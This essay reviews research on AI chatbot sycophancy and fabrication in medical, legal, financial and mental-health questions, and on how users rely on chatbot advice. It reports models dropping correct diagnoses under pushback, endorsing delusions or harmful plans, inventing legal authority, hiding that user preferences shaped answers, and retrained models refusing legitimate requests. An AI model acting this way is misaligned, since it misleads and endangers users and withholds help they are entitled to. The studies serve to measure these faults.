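The strongest test of whether the stakes change the behaviour would vary only the stakes. Researchers could write three prompts in which a user states the same false belief, such as that two particular medicines are safe together, in the same words and with the same confidence. In one the user is writing a quiz, in another the user has both packets open on the table, and in the third the user gives no reason for asking. If the model endorses the belief about equally often in all three, its behaviour is constant and the difference in harm comes from the setting. If it endorses the belief much less often when the packets are open, it is adjusting to the stakes. The prompt with no stated reason would show how much that adjustment depends on the user volunteering the right details.

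Even a large adjustment would not by itself show that the benign view is right. In the invented example, the loss rose a thousandfold, so $q \cdot a \cdot (1-c)$ would have to fall a thousandfold to leave the expected harm unchanged. Neither $a$ nor $c$ appears in a transcript of the model's replies, so finding out whether this happens requires experiments in which people receive a bad answer and have something to lose by trusting it. Similar experiments could test praise by adding compliments to otherwise identical answers and seeing whether anyone's decisions change.

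Measuring $L$ means looking at what happened to people afterwards. Court files and medical case reports can establish that a severe loss occurred, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate because they omit the conversations that ended well. Usage data can show how many serious conversations took place, but usually not how they turned out. These sources also lack a comparison with similar people who searched the web, asked a friend or went ahead without advice. Without that comparison, researchers may blame a chatbot for a mistake its user would have made anyway, or excuse it for one that a pharmacist would have caught.

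## Tests of models on medical, legal, financial and mental-health questions

Chatbots do not always become careful when a subject is serious. Several research groups have asked them serious questions and counted how often they deferred to the user. The groups found plenty of flattery and fabrication, at rates from under 1% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counted.

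Few of the tests include a casual version of the same question, so they can show that flattery and overconfidence persist on serious subjects, but rarely whether they are weaker there than in small talk.

### Two names for one drug

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, which the British call paracetamol, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on requests that treated a brand-name drug and its generic as different drugs, using 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, complied 47 times. In the group's earlier work, the same models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they complied despite having the information needed to spot the mistake. A reader who believed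 such an answer might take both products and double the dose.

Chen and colleagues also tried the trick on cancer drugs, singers, writers with pen names, and places. GPT-4o-mini refused only 12 of 100 requests about cancer drugs, and the researchers describe a similar pattern in the other subjects. This is consistent with the seriousness of the subject making little difference to the model's responses.

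The fault was fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers told GPT-4 and GPT-4o that they could refuse, and prompted them to recall the facts first, both models rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests about cancer drugs, up from 12, but gave the right reason for only 79. The retrained model also complied with just 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a retrained Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues see this as a balance between safety and usefulness. Twenty requests is a tiny sample, but a pharmacy assistant that refused two in five legitimate requests would not stay in use for long.

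### Diagnoses under pressure

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to diagnose 897 written cases, then objected to each diagnosis four times. The first objection expressed mild confusion, the second repeated a misconception, the third offered a personal anecdote and the fourth questioned the AI's credibility. After all four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still held its original diagnosis in 94.2% of cases, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5, 38.6% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The two Claude models in the test dropped more than half of their diagnoses after the first and mildest objection.

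These figures count every changed answer as a failure, even when the first diagnosis was wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. OpenAI's o4-mini both wrote the objections and judged the replies, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them instead, every model appeared steadier. Kim and colleagues also ran the Claude models without extended thinking and capped their replies at 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, which may have lowered their scores.

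A second test used 1,000 questions about biomedical research, each with the answer yes, no or maybe. Nearly all the models did worse on this test. Gemini 3 Pro was the steadiest but still changed half its answers. GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its correct answers but only 68.4% of its incorrect ones, and most of the other models also gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that pressure removes the answers a patient most needs. The imbalance may instead arise because OpenAI's models tended to settle on "maybe", which is hard to argue against. If "maybe" is usually the wrong answer in this test, wrong answers will change less often regardless of a model's biomedical knowledge.

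In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) distinguished between models adopting a patient's wrong diagnosis and models only abandoning their own. They asked nine models for a ranked list of diagnoses in 1,391 cases, rewritten as patients' descriptions of their symptoms. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. The wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease or an illness the researchers had invented. Models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in another 19.5% they replaced their own diagnosis with a third.

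Two of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are the free models behind the most widely used chatbots in late 2026. When the patient insisted on a plausible alternative, Sonnet adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and Luna in 15.7%. They almost never accepted an invented disease (0% and 2.8%), whereas Google's older Gemma 3 27B did so half the time. But Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative. Switching to a third diagnosis that is equally wrong is not quite flattery, but the patient has still lost a correct answer by arguing. On cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, both models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy under pressure.

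Other groups report much lower rates. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), Ping, Çarık and colleagues ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. They challenged only initially correct answers, challenged them once, and counted a failure only if the model adopted the user's specific false claim, which happened in 6.99% of trials. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (2026), Hazare, Goel and colleagues tested five recent commercial models on 200 invented cases in which all the models had first agreed on the correct treatment. They found that 7.1% of responses gave in.

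| Study | Pressure | What counts as giving in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | One challenge | A correct answer gives way to the user's false claim | 0.4% to 14.1%, by model |
| Hazare and colleagues | Nine kinds of user | A correct treatment recommendation gives way | 2.4% to 15.3%, by model |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Three challenges | The patient's wrong diagnosis moves to the top | 23.2% on average |
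| Manoranjan and colleagues | Three challenges | Any change of leading diagnosis | 42.7% on average |
| Kim and colleagues | Four challenges | Any reversal of the first diagnosis | 5.8% to 95.3%, by model |

How often models give in also depends on who the user claims to be. When users in Ping and colleagues' trials challenged an answer, the odds of the model giving in were 2.62 times as high for those claiming to be physicians as for laypeople, and 2.19 times as high for medical students. Hazare and colleagues also found medical students unusually persuasive, at 19.3%, but authority figures swayed the models less than vulnerable users did. The most persuasive patient in Manoranjan and colleagues' study claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing, and won the model over 43.0% of the time. People with rare diseases do say this, often with good reason, so developers cannot simply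 train chatbots to ignore such claims.

Results on timing also conflict. Ping and colleagues found models nearly three times as likely to give in when the false claim came after a correct answer as when it came with the original question. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, had found more flattery when the user's claim came first, in a test that covered mathematics as well as medicine. The two studies used different models, and it's not clear which result would hold for the chatbots people use now.

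### Signs of caution, and their limits

A few results suggest that models are more careful when the danger is obvious. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 20 models in 1,875 simulated emergency-room encounters in which patients pressed for care that medical campaigns advise against. The models gave in to 38.8% of requests for scans and 25.0% of requests for opioids, which are addictive and can kill. In Ping and colleagues' trials, models accepted 16.6% of false claims about how common a disease is or who is at risk, but only 3.3% of false claims about treatment.

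Both gaps would appear if models were more cautious when a mistake could hurt someone, but they have other possible causes. Developers may have trained specifically on opioid requests, and models may have learned more about treatments than about prevalence figures. The caution is also partial. Models gave in to one in four insistent patients who asked for opioids they didn't need, and a doctor who did the same would soon lose their licence. Individual models in *SycoEval-EM* ranged from never giving in to always doing so.

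Models are overconfident in medicine too. Manoranjan and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each diagnosis, and the models gave almost every leading diagnosis a 4 or a 5. Yet more than half of the cases came from a collection so hard that the researchers left its accuracy figures out of their main results. When the patient disagreed without naming an alternative, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 93.5% of the diagnoses it had rated 5. The lowest rate they report is 26.7%, for MedGemma, a version of Gemma that Google trained on medical material.

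Extra reasoning does not reliably help models resist pressure. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, studied "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models were very accurate without pressure, but when a supposed authority pressed them, their reasoning often justified the user's wrong suggestion. Ping and colleagues found that when two reasoning models spent more than 40% of their reasoning re-examining their own earlier answer, they gave in about 77% of the time, compared with under 2% when they did little of this. The re-examination may be a symptom of giving in rather than its cause.

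All of this evidence comes from written cases and scripted patients. Real patients leave out symptoms, misremember dates and use few clinical terms, and some stop arguing after one reply. The tests measure how readily a model drops a good answer, but they don't measure how often a patient would have acted on the bad answer that replaced it.

### Legal research and invented authority

The best-known tests on legal questions concern fabrication more than flattery. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots checkable questions about US federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88% of the time. The models also tended to accept a false legal premise in a question.

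Companies that sell legal databases tried to reduce hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches real cases and statutes before it answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal queries. The tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of them, which was less often than GPT-4 without a legal database but far more often than some of the marketing had promised.

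Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination broadly, counting any answer that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support the claim. The second kind of error may be worse for a busy lawyer than an invented case, because the citation leads to a real document and looks correct until somebody reads that document. Some queries contained a deliberate mistake, such as one asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but one of the tools accepted the premise and added further false details.

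The queries were designed to be difficult, so the failure rate in a lawyer's ordinary work could be lower. The products also date from 2024, so their percentages should not be read as current. The finding that supplying the right documents reduces errors without eliminating them generalizes better. Ping and colleagues found the same in medicine when they put the verified answer into the model's instructions. When the user's false claim came with the question, the rate at which the model accepted it fell from 3.73% to 1.34%. When the user raised the claim afterwards, as a challenge, the rate fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%. Lawyers are supposed to check every citation, and judges have sanctioned many who did not.

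### Financial questions and the user's preferences

Financial tests provide some of the strongest evidence both for and against the view that flattery and overconfidence are benign. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) at Writer, a company that develops AI for businesses, tested eight models on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' finances. They applied three kinds of pressure. In a rebuttal, the user rejects the model's answer and asks it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposes a wrong answer. In the third condition, the user doesn't object, but the model receives personal information suggesting that the user would favour an incorrect answer.

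| Share of FinanceBench answers correct | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | Contrary preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the financial questions after the user rejected all its answers, right or wrong. It got a second attempt at the questions it had missed and evidently kept most of its correct answers. In the medical tests, a single objection was often enough to change a model's answer. The difference probably arises because a model can look up a figure in a company's accounts again, whereas a diagnosis is a judgement. How easily a model can check its answer varies between fields along with the stakes, so comparing fields cannot isolate the effect of stakes.

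The preferences lowered scores far more than open disagreement did. Opus 4.5 fell to 0.55 with the preferences but scored 0.83 when the researchers added neutral information instead, so most of the drop came from the content of the preferences rather than the extra text. The drop was usually smaller when the model received the preferences through a memory tool, as it might in a commercial product, but Gemini 3 Pro still fell to 0.39. Using a separate model to filter out the biasing material brought Opus 4.5 back only to 0.71.

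Following a preference is sometimes right. A fund manager's saved profile might record that she always leaves one-off costs out of profit. If she asks how much a company earned, a chatbot serves her well by leaving them out and telling her so. If it doesn't tell her, she may pass the number to a colleague who mistakes it for the published one. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often models disclosed that the preferences had affected their answers. With the preferences in the prompt, Opus 4.5 disclosed this in 49% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 41% and GPT-5.2 in 26%. On a second test, in which models used tools to search company filings and received the preferences from memory, GPT-5.2 disclosed it 2% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did.

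The user is unlikely to notice this kind of flattery, because she never stated a view in the conversation and the answer contains no praise. However, the researchers wrote each synthetic preference to conflict with the correct answer to a particular question, and most real profiles would be irrelevant to most questions. The results therefore show that models are vulnerable to this kind of flattery, but not how often it happens at a bank.

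### Dangerous plans and delusions

In mental health, the user's false belief is often the illness itself. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models and six built for mental-health work. One part of the test used statements describing people's plans that were irresponsible, self-destructive or harmful to others. About half of the models rejected fewer than 50% of these statements. GPT-4o-mini rejected 36.0%, and Simpsybot, a counselling model, rejected 35.4%.

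GPT-4o-mini had also been the most accurate of the twelve models at sorting messages into types of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or drug withdrawal. Evidently a model can label danger well when asked and still go along with a dangerous plan when a user announces one. That is a reason to doubt that models will become careful on their own once they can recognise a serious situation. However, failing to reject a plan is not always the same as encouraging it, and another model, GPT-4.1, judged the responses.

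*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Josh Au Yeung and colleagues, followed delusions as they developed over 12 steps of conversation. The study used 16 scenarios and scored whether the model confirmed the delusion, helped with something harmful, or suggested getting help, according to *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025), a news article in a medical journal. Every model failed to some degree, and failures were more common in subtle scenarios. Similarly, models in the medical tests did somewhat better when the danger was obvious.

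Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. The order was nearly reversed in Kim and colleagues' medical test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash defended its diagnoses and slightly newer Claude models dropped theirs. A hospital that chose a chatbot because it stood by its diagnoses might therefore get one that goes along with delusions. The reversal also fits the evidence from model internals that flattery is several separate behaviours.

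Scripted users are a weak test because they don't react to what the model says. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, regardless of how the models replied. Even an excellent answer on day five could not change the user's message on day six. The exception was Claude Opus 4.1, which ended the conversation on the last day.

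*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations. Eighteen people who had suffered psychological harm, including delusions, gave the researchers their chat histories, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages, replayed each one to the model being tested up to a given message from the user, and scored the new reply for 16 behaviours. Four of these form a "delusional" category, which includes endorsing the user's delusion. The original replies scored 86.2% in this category, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

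The first of those numbers is a poor baseline because Moore and colleagues picked these passages for the bad replies they contained, so even the same model would probably look better on a second try. Comparing the two reruns is fairer and still shows a drop of more than two-thirds. The test may also understate the newer models' improvement, because each one continues a conversation that an older model had already steered into delusion. A better model might never have let it get that far. GPT-5.1 labeled the replies using a method that had agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

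Short tests probably understate the problem. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of the test passage, a model failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, found a similar effect with everyday chats. They collected two weeks of ordinary conversations from 38 students, then asked models for advice on personal disputes with and without that history. With the history, the share of overly agreeable answers rose from 59% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 89% to 91% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Casual conversation can therefore affect a serious one later in the same chat, which makes it harder to treat the two as separate settings.

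### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to be kind may do harm even if plain praise does not. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported in *Nature* that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more likely to validate a user's mistaken beliefs. In a 2025 version of the paper, they described the same experiment on five models and reported that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical questions. The effect was stronger when users said they were sad. The models still did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

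Companies tune a model's warmth for companionship and casual chat, but people also ask the same model about chest pain. Anyone who defends flattery by saying a little excess warmth is acceptable has to count the errors that come with it.

Warmth and accuracy do not have to conflict, however. In Kim and colleagues' transcripts, Gemini and Claude models were about equally ready to tell users that they had made an "excellent" point, but Gemini models then explained why the original diagnosis still stood, while Claude models more often went on to agree. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers train models to respond as Gemini did, a pattern they call "Yes, but…", though they have not tested whether this would reduce flattery.

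### Whether newer models do better

The strongest objection to these findings is that the worst results come from old models. GPT-4o, which failed every one of Chen and colleagues' drug questions, is no longer a leading model. Among the nine models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested in 2026, the two newest commercial ones were the least likely to adopt a patient's mistaken belief. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 helped with something harmful in fewer than 1% of its replies. It discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the replies that called for it, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. Developers have clearly made progress on these failures.

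Progress has been uneven. GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3% for delusional replies, and its successor GPT-4o scored about 50%. The rate then fell with GPT-5.4. Not all newer models from other companies improved. The version of xAI's Grok 4.20 that answers without reasoning first still scored about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% for a group of behaviours that includes declaring romantic affection for the user, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these tests covers models released in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

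Models have improved most in plainly dangerous situations. GPT-5.4 almost never helps a user do harm, but it flatters the users in *DelusionEval* in about 21% of replies, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo did. Claude Sonnet 5 rejects every invented disease but still accepts one in every nine or ten plausible wrong diagnoses. A patient or an anxious relative would find these remaining errors the hardest to spot, because they don't look alarming.

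## Experiments on whether people take more care when more is at stake

Users might take more care when a question is serious, even though chatbots do not reliably do so. Someone who accepts a film recommendation without a thought may double-check an answer about chest pain. If so, users' caution would offset the higher stakes. In the expected-harm formula, users would become less likely to act on an answer and more likely to catch its errors as the possible loss grows.

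Older psychology research partly supports the idea that people take more care when more is at stake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that people withhold more answers when mistakes have worse consequences, and that they usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. Recent experiments with chatbots support the idea less, although few of them vary the stakes.

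### Advice on health, careers and relationships

The largest trial of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered questions about what they had done since.

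Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it to stress safety or to be specific made no reliable difference to how many people followed its advice, but giving it the participant's personal details raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%.

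To measure the stakes, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the most important piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it was to reverse and how long it would take to carry out, then combined the ratings into one score. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and the rate stayed above 60% even in the "high" and "very high" bands. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, so developers should build in safeguards rather than count on users' discretion.

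That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The estimated effect of stakes was slightly negative (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.01), so people may have been slightly less likely to follow serious advice. Very few conversations reached the top of the scale, and the researchers left seven people with very-high-stakes advice off their chart because the groups were too small. They also scored how severe each person's problem was, separately from how drastic the advice was. People with moderately severe problems followed the advice most often, and people with very severe problems followed it least often, at 62%. This last group may have been warier, or their advice may have been harder to carry out within three weeks.

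It also makes sense to follow an adviser as often on large matters as on small ones if its advice is nearly always good, as it was here. A separate model screened every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards, they judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what was harmful, so the figure is approximate. The researchers would have had to let some bad advice through to find out whether people notice it when it matters.

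The 75.6% figure is also self-reported. Nobody checked whether participants had seen the doctor or spoken to their boss, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. This effect could be large, since nearly 60% of the hobby group, who had only chatted about a pastime, also said they had followed advice. The 16-point gap between the groups is therefore better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6% alone.

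Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Symptoms of depression or anxiety got markedly worse in roughly 6–8% of participants, regardless of the type of conversation. These results are reassuring about one short, filtered conversation, but the trial did not test months of daily use or people in crisis.

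In an exploratory analysis, a chatbot's overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed its advice, but people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot gave them unnecessary compliments. The researchers did not vary the compliments, so the chatbot may have given more praise to people who were already keen to act. If the link is causal, even plain praise can do harm.

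### Ten cents for a right answer

Marcoccia and colleagues varied the stakes and made sure the advice was bad. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, and the model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

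In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. People who could consult an AI, but were free to ignore it, declined only 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments divided people into four groups, with or without AI and with or without money at stake. In the groups playing for money, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for chatbots, with its threshold set at 50%.

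| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know", no money | "I don't know", money | Correct, no money | Correct, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminder with every question | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
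| | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 in the experiment with reminders. They also gave more correct answers in every experiment in which they had AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to use it. This supports the idea that people correct for higher stakes by taking more care.

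But the improvement was small compared with the damage. Even with money at stake and a reminder on every question, people with AI declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% right, while people without it declined 41% and got 27% right. On those averages, the payment rule would have cost a typical person with AI about 36 cents over the six questions and a typical person without it about 3 cents, while writing "I don't know" every time would have cost nothing.

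Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people said "I don't know", but they found no measurable weakening. Money raised the rate by about as many percentage points with AI as without it. The proportional increase was larger with AI, from 2% to 8%, but people with AI still answered nearly every question.

Participants' confidence helps explain why playing for money made so little difference. In the experiment that stated the payment rule once, people playing for money without AI rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average and got 33% of the questions right, so they were quite well calibrated. With AI, their confidence was 73.5 and they got 17% right. Someone who feels 73% sure of an answer should take an even-money bet on it. Raising the stakes makes people act on their doubts, so it does little when they have none. These people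 may have been as cautious as the payment rule required and still lost, because the chatbot had made them more confident in their answers.

Participants could not have known that this AI was nearly always wrong on these questions, and leading models are much better. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A person used to such models might reasonably trust a confident answer about a football shirt. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Still, people with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so some of them must have abandoned answers they would have got right on their own.

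A similar pattern appears when people can work out the answer for themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and gave feedback after each puzzle, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered accuracy.

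The sums in these experiments are tiny. In the film quiz, the most anyone could win or lose was 60 cents, which is more than the base payment of 30p but less than what is at stake in almost any serious question a person would bring to a chatbot. Larger sums, or the risk of embarrassment, might well close more of the gap. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which holding people accountable for their accuracy made them rely less on automated aids, so a lawyer who has to sign a filing may check more than a quiz player.

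But the experiments also told people what was at stake, which doesn't usually happen in everyday life. When Marcoccia and colleagues stated the payment rule only once, at the start, money had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know". The effect was significant only when a reminder accompanied every question. The reminders may not be the cause, because participants in the experiment without them also rated their confidence, which may have encouraged guessing. A person who asks a chatbot about two medicines gets no on-screen reminder of the harm a wrong answer could do.

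### Whether a careful user can catch the error

To check an answer, users need the ability as well as the motivation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of a medical problem as though it were their own, then named the conditions it might be and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

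When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

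Some of the loss came from what participants told the models. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 participants left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them added more later. With incomplete descriptions, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66–73% of conversations, well below their performance alone.

More information was lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Participants did discount the chatbot's advice, often leaving out its correct suggestions, but they were poor at telling which suggestions to discount. One participant explained a choice by saying that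 "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models' inconsistency made the task harder. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Reading the second reply carefully would not have revealed that a slightly different message produced the opposite advice.

Bean and colleagues did not vary the stakes, and nobody in the study was ill. Participants received £2.25 whatever they answered. Someone who really had such a headache would have far more reason to describe it fully and get a second opinion, but might also be frightened and in pain. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would score higher on their own. It is less clear whether people would do better with them, because much of the problem was in the exchange between person and chatbot. The researchers also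 replaced the human participants with simulated ones, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Tests that rely on simulated patients may therefore make chatbots look more useful than they are.

### Why asking more questions may not help

A worried user may try to be careful by questioning the chatbot at length. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue mathematically that this can backfire, even for someone who reasons perfectly.

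Suppose a person has seen some evidence $d_0$ and considers several hypotheses $h$, each with probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. They pick one, $h^*$, in proportion to those probabilities and tell the chatbot about it. An unbiased source would ignore the guess and reply with an example $d_1$ drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example drawn from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the examples one would expect if the guess were true. The person takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the guesses people might make and all the examples they might then receive, the result is

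$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

On average, people's beliefs end up where they began, because the examples reflect only what people already believed and so cannot move the group towards the truth. But each person keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess, and becomes surer of it.

An invented case shows how fast this can happen. Someone is looking for the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks "even numbers going up in twos" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. The narrower rule allows far fewer sequences, so suppose 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under it. After a chatbot offers two examples of this kind, the person should favour the narrower rule by 100 to 1. This reasoning is correct, but the chatbot would have offered the same examples whichever rule was true.

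Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of this puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences, following instructions that varied by group.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
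|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, and only about 6% found the rule. About five times as many people found it when the examples were random, because random examples soon contradicted their first ideas. Batista and Griffiths also told one version to validate people enthusiastically, without saying how it should choose examples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments, though the difference is small.

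Some of these comparisons are weak. The difference between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the most confused people left, the random group was less successful than it appears.

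Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their puzzle is abstract and that little depends on it. But their mathematics does not include stakes, so the same problem could arise in serious use. If a chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, someone anxious enough to ask twenty questions will end up more certain than someone who asks one, but no better informed. A useful check has to come from a source that doesn't know what the user hopes to hear, such as a pharmacist or a new conversation that starts with a neutral question. No experiment has tested whether people turn to such sources more often when they have more to lose.

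### Quarrels and donations

Many serious questions have no answer that a user could look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about how to treat other people. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. The models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the human advisers did. On 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

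Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

People who talked to the approving chatbot about a conflict of their own rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43–62% more in the right and were 21–28% less willing to make amends.

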